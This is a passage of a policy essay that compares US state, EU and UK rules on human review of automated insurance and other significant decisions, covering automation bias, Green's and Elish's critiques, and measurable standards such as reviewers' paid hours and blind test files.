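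Georgia's legislators strengthened their bill without settling this point. An earlier draft, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, would have stopped software from being the sole basis of a refusal and from superseding the clinical peer's judgement. The version that passed, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, still protects the peer's judgement, but instead of the "sole basis" test it requires a person to first conduct a review "in which a clinical peer participates". A peer who reads a case for one minute and agrees with the software has still participated, and the software has not superseded the peer's judgement.

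Texas went further than all four. Its law prohibits using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and its definition of such systems includes those that only recommend a decision. An insurer in Texas would struggle to defend a refusal that began as a model's proposal, however long the doctor spent reviewing it. The ban removes the risk of automation bias at that step, but it could also prevent the doctor from using a good model to find something they missed in the record.

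Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in KFF Health News's *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a person to sign off on AI's proposals but doesn't specify what that means or how much review is enough. He added that people tend over time to approve whatever a computer suggests. California's list of what to consider and Arizona's requirement of independent judgement address part of his criticism, but neither specifies how a regulator should distinguish a doctor who considered a patient's history from one who only ticked a box saying she had.

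### Patients and software outside the state laws

Many patients get no protection from these laws. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules, and most workers with coverage through an employer are in one, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). ERISA entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review, but the government has not explained how that applies to AI.

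The promise of human review can still be enforced. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients. The department could act without a law about AI because it needed only evidence that nobody had looked at the claims.

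In a survey of 93 insurers by state regulators, 68% of the companies that sell individual health insurance were using or exploring AI to approve requests, and 12% to refuse them, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The 12% figure casts some doubt on insurers' frequent claim that their software never refuses care, but it counts use and exploration together, so the share of insurers whose software actually refused requests could be much smaller.

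The Trump administration wants to preempt, or override, many state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that conflicting state laws are already preempted. None of these actions is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that a challenge to the executive order would very likely succeed, because the power to preempt generally belongs to Congress.

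Companies have practical reasons to want a single national standard. One plan told MACPAC that getting new software approved takes substantial time because the process differs from state to state. A national rule would also spare vendors from building a different review step for each state. PYMNTS reports in *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* that the National Governors Association responded in November that Washington should handle national risks while states keep control over how AI is used in fields they already oversee, which include health insurance.

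The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would probably leave the insurance laws in place. It covers only developers that train very large models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and it preserves state rules for those who deploy or use AI, such as insurers. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand even for developers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and speakers at a Washington conference were still arguing over preemption on December 1, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Arizona's law may be the safest of the four because it only requires a doctor to exercise independent judgment, and a court that struck down state rules on AI would have trouble applying its ruling to that requirement.

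### Europe's right to human intervention

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Software may still decide alone when a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For health data, the exceptions apply only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

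Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might escape it by adding a person who presses a button. In guidelines published in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The insurer's doctor has authority and competence but did not look at the data, so a regulator that followed the guidelines would probably treat the refusal as solely automated. The refusal could still be legal, but the insurer would need one of the exceptions and would have to provide the safeguards.

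The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused somebody a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without the ruling, applicants could be left without an explanation, since the bank could not explain the score and the bureau, which could, would not have to.

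The judgment shifts the question from whether a person took part to how much that person influenced the decision. For the knee scan, this would depend on how often the insurer's doctors depart from the model's proposals, which is also the central question in the lawsuit over nH Predict. However, the judgment concerned a score that one company sells to another, and a court might treat an insurer's own model differently. Frequent agreement between the doctors and the model would also be ambiguous, as it was for the radiologists who came to reject fewer flagged blood clots.

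Britain has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions have been in force since February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if asked. The old restrictions remain for sensitive information, including health data. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The old restrictions would apply to the knee-scan refusal only if one minute with a summary is not meaningful involvement, and Parliament did not settle whether it is.

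A right to review after the decision depends on people using it. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 patients. If 20 of them ask for a review and every review succeeds, 80 wrongful refusals stand. A hurried doctor who caught only a third of the mistakes beforehand would leave about 67. Review afterwards is still worth having because people can supply facts that the file lacks, as a loan applicant such as the boatyard's owner could by explaining the flood. It works best when waiting does little harm, as when a bank can reopen a loan application next month. A patient who needs rehabilitation now may have no use for a favourable answer in six weeks.

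### California's definition of human involvement

The clearest definition of a real human decision comes from California's privacy regulator. Its regulations on automated decision-making cover significant decisions about people's finances, housing, education, work and health care. Businesses must comply with them from January 2027. A decision has human involvement only if the person:

- knows how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision;
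- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The insurer's doctor meets the first and third conditions and fails the second. The regulations wouldn't normally apply to her, because the state's privacy law exempts most medical information that health privacy laws already protect. But the definition fits her case better than most of the health insurance statutes, because it has separate conditions for her knowledge, her work and her power. An employer who gave a manager a one-line recommendation to reject a job applicant, and no time to read the application, would fail the same condition.

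A lack of real human review does not make the decision unlawful, but the business must then warn people before using the software, explain its decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. For some decisions, a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Employers can choose between paying for real reviews and accepting these duties, which seems sensible, but this arrangement will fail if businesses claim human involvement and nobody checks.

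In September 2026, California passed a law prohibiting AI from making firing decisions alone. Such a limit depends on what counts as a human decision. If software lists forty workers for dismissal and a manager confirms the list in one click, a court has to decide whether the manager made those decisions or the software made them alone.

### Competent supervision of the system

The EU's AI Act focuses more on equipping people to oversee AI systems than on individual decisions. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,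 authority and support.

Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. The Act requires individual confirmation only for biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Competent supervision can therefore mean auditing samples, watching for changes in the refusal rate and shutting the system down when something goes wrong. An insurer whose doctors did this work might catch a misreading of scanned letters sooner than one whose doctors each confirm hundreds of refusals, but the patient with the knee injury would still have received a refusal that nobody checked.

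Under Article 26, the patient's best argument would be that a doctor with one minute per file lacks the necessary support. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but not a private insurer's decisions on individual treatments. The list does include public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for health care and other essential benefits, so the argument would work better against a public authority.

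The EU postponed these duties from August 2026. They now begin on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to decide users' complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. That wording could allow one moderator to oversee software that handles thousands of complaints, provided the moderator has some part in the decisions, but it does not specify how large a part. If the moderator looks at each complaint, one minute may be enough, because a post and the rule it allegedly broke fit on one screen. The insurer's doctor had the same amount of time for a medical record that may run to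 dozens of pages. A single minimum time for all reviews would therefore make little sense.

### Green and Elish on what the reviewer is for

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when everyone obeys them. His 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 policies and makes two objections. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality. Second, the policies legitimise the algorithms, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool and answer critics by pointing to the person who has the final say, so nobody has to show that the tool is good enough to use.

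Green's first objection is broader than the earlier cases support. It fits most of the bail judges, but Allegheny's call screeners noticed many scores that were too low, and they had the kind of access to records that the insurer's doctor lacks. His second objection is stronger. Medicare, for example, could promise that clinicians would decide every refusal under WISeR without having any figures on how many bad refusals they stop.

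He would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before using it. The public could then review and reject the plan. Under such a rule, an insurer would have to test whether its doctors catch the model's mistakes before relying on their review. This is more demanding than any of the health insurance laws, and it would delay some useful software. But a test on a few hundred old files is a small burden compared with the harm of years of wrongful refusals.

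Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people in automated systems can take the blame for failures over which they had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the controls and the automation had made those errors more likely.

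The insurer's doctor is in a similar position. In Iowa she would sign the refusal, and in California the notice to the patient's doctor would give her name and direct telephone number. Neither document would show that her employer allowed one minute per file or that the model had misread the letter, so if the patient's knee got worse, the record would show only that a qualified professional had made a mistake.

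### Accountability and the right to be heard

A signature can still be useful even if the signer does not make the decision more accurate. California requires a telephone number, which lets the patient's doctor call the reviewer and tell her where to find the letter. Iowa's law lets the requesting doctor demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days of a refusal. People who receive bad news about their health or income also have a reasonable claim to an answer from somebody who can understand their objection and act on it, and Green's evidence about error rates is not relevant to that claim.

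Elish's concern is a good reason to penalize whoever controls the workload. California fines the insurer, and Iowa's insurance commissioner can suspend a review company's authority after a pattern of violations. Neither law needs to mainly target the individual doctor. A doctor who knows the company will be fined for one-minute reviews also has a better argument when she asks her manager for more time.

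A named doctor who is accountable for refusals and answers the telephone can correct them only one at a time, and only for patients whose own doctors have time to call. The other patients with scanned letters need the insurer to find the fault in the model.

### Standards that a regulator could enforce

Most of these laws leave "review" vague, but regulators could define it without waiting for a legislature to perfect the wording. A review is meaningful if the reviewer would have departed from the automated decision when the record called for it. Regulators can test whether this holds in practice by looking at the reviewer's time, competence and authority.

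Time is the easiest to check. Payroll is harder to fake than a computer log of how long a file stayed open, since a doctor can leave a file open during lunch. If an insurer paid its doctors for 100 hours of review in a month in which they refused 3,000 requests, they spent at most two minutes on each refusal, on average. Spending twelve minutes on each would have taken 600 hours, or about four doctors working full time. A regulator could ask for the paid hours and the number of refusals without seeing any patient's file. It could then check which documents the doctors opened, because a doctor who never opened the attachments cannot have considered the attached letter.

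Iowa's rule on specialties is a reasonable standard of professional competence, but a doctor can meet it without knowing the model's typical mistakes, such as overlooking scanned letters. California's privacy regulator was therefore right to include the ability to interpret the software's output.

Authority is hard to judge from a job description. An insurer's doctor may have formal authority to approve a scan, but she will hesitate to use it if her manager questions every approval and never questions a refusal. Regulators could compare the explanations an insurer demands for approvals with those it demands for refusals, and check whether doctors who often disagree with the model receive fewer files or smaller bonuses.

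A reviewer with enough time, training and freedom may still miss the letter, so the most convincing test would measure results. The insurer could take 100 old requests that independent doctors consider justified, attach a proposed refusal to each, and mix them with 100 requests that deserve refusal. Its reviewers would decide all 200 without knowing which were which, and their decisions would not affect any real patient. If they confirmed 90 of the 100 wrong refusals, their signatures would offer almost no protection. If they reversed 80 of the wrong refusals and still refused most of the requests that deserved it, the insurer would have the evidence that Green wants.

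Some states have begun to collect related figures. Maryland requires insurers to report their refusals every quarter and state whether AI played a part, and Washington requires a count of requests refused with AI's help (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). Regulators can use these figures to spot a sudden rise in refusals, but not to tell a careful refusal from one made in a minute. Adding reviewers' paid hours and their results on test files would let regulators make that distinction.
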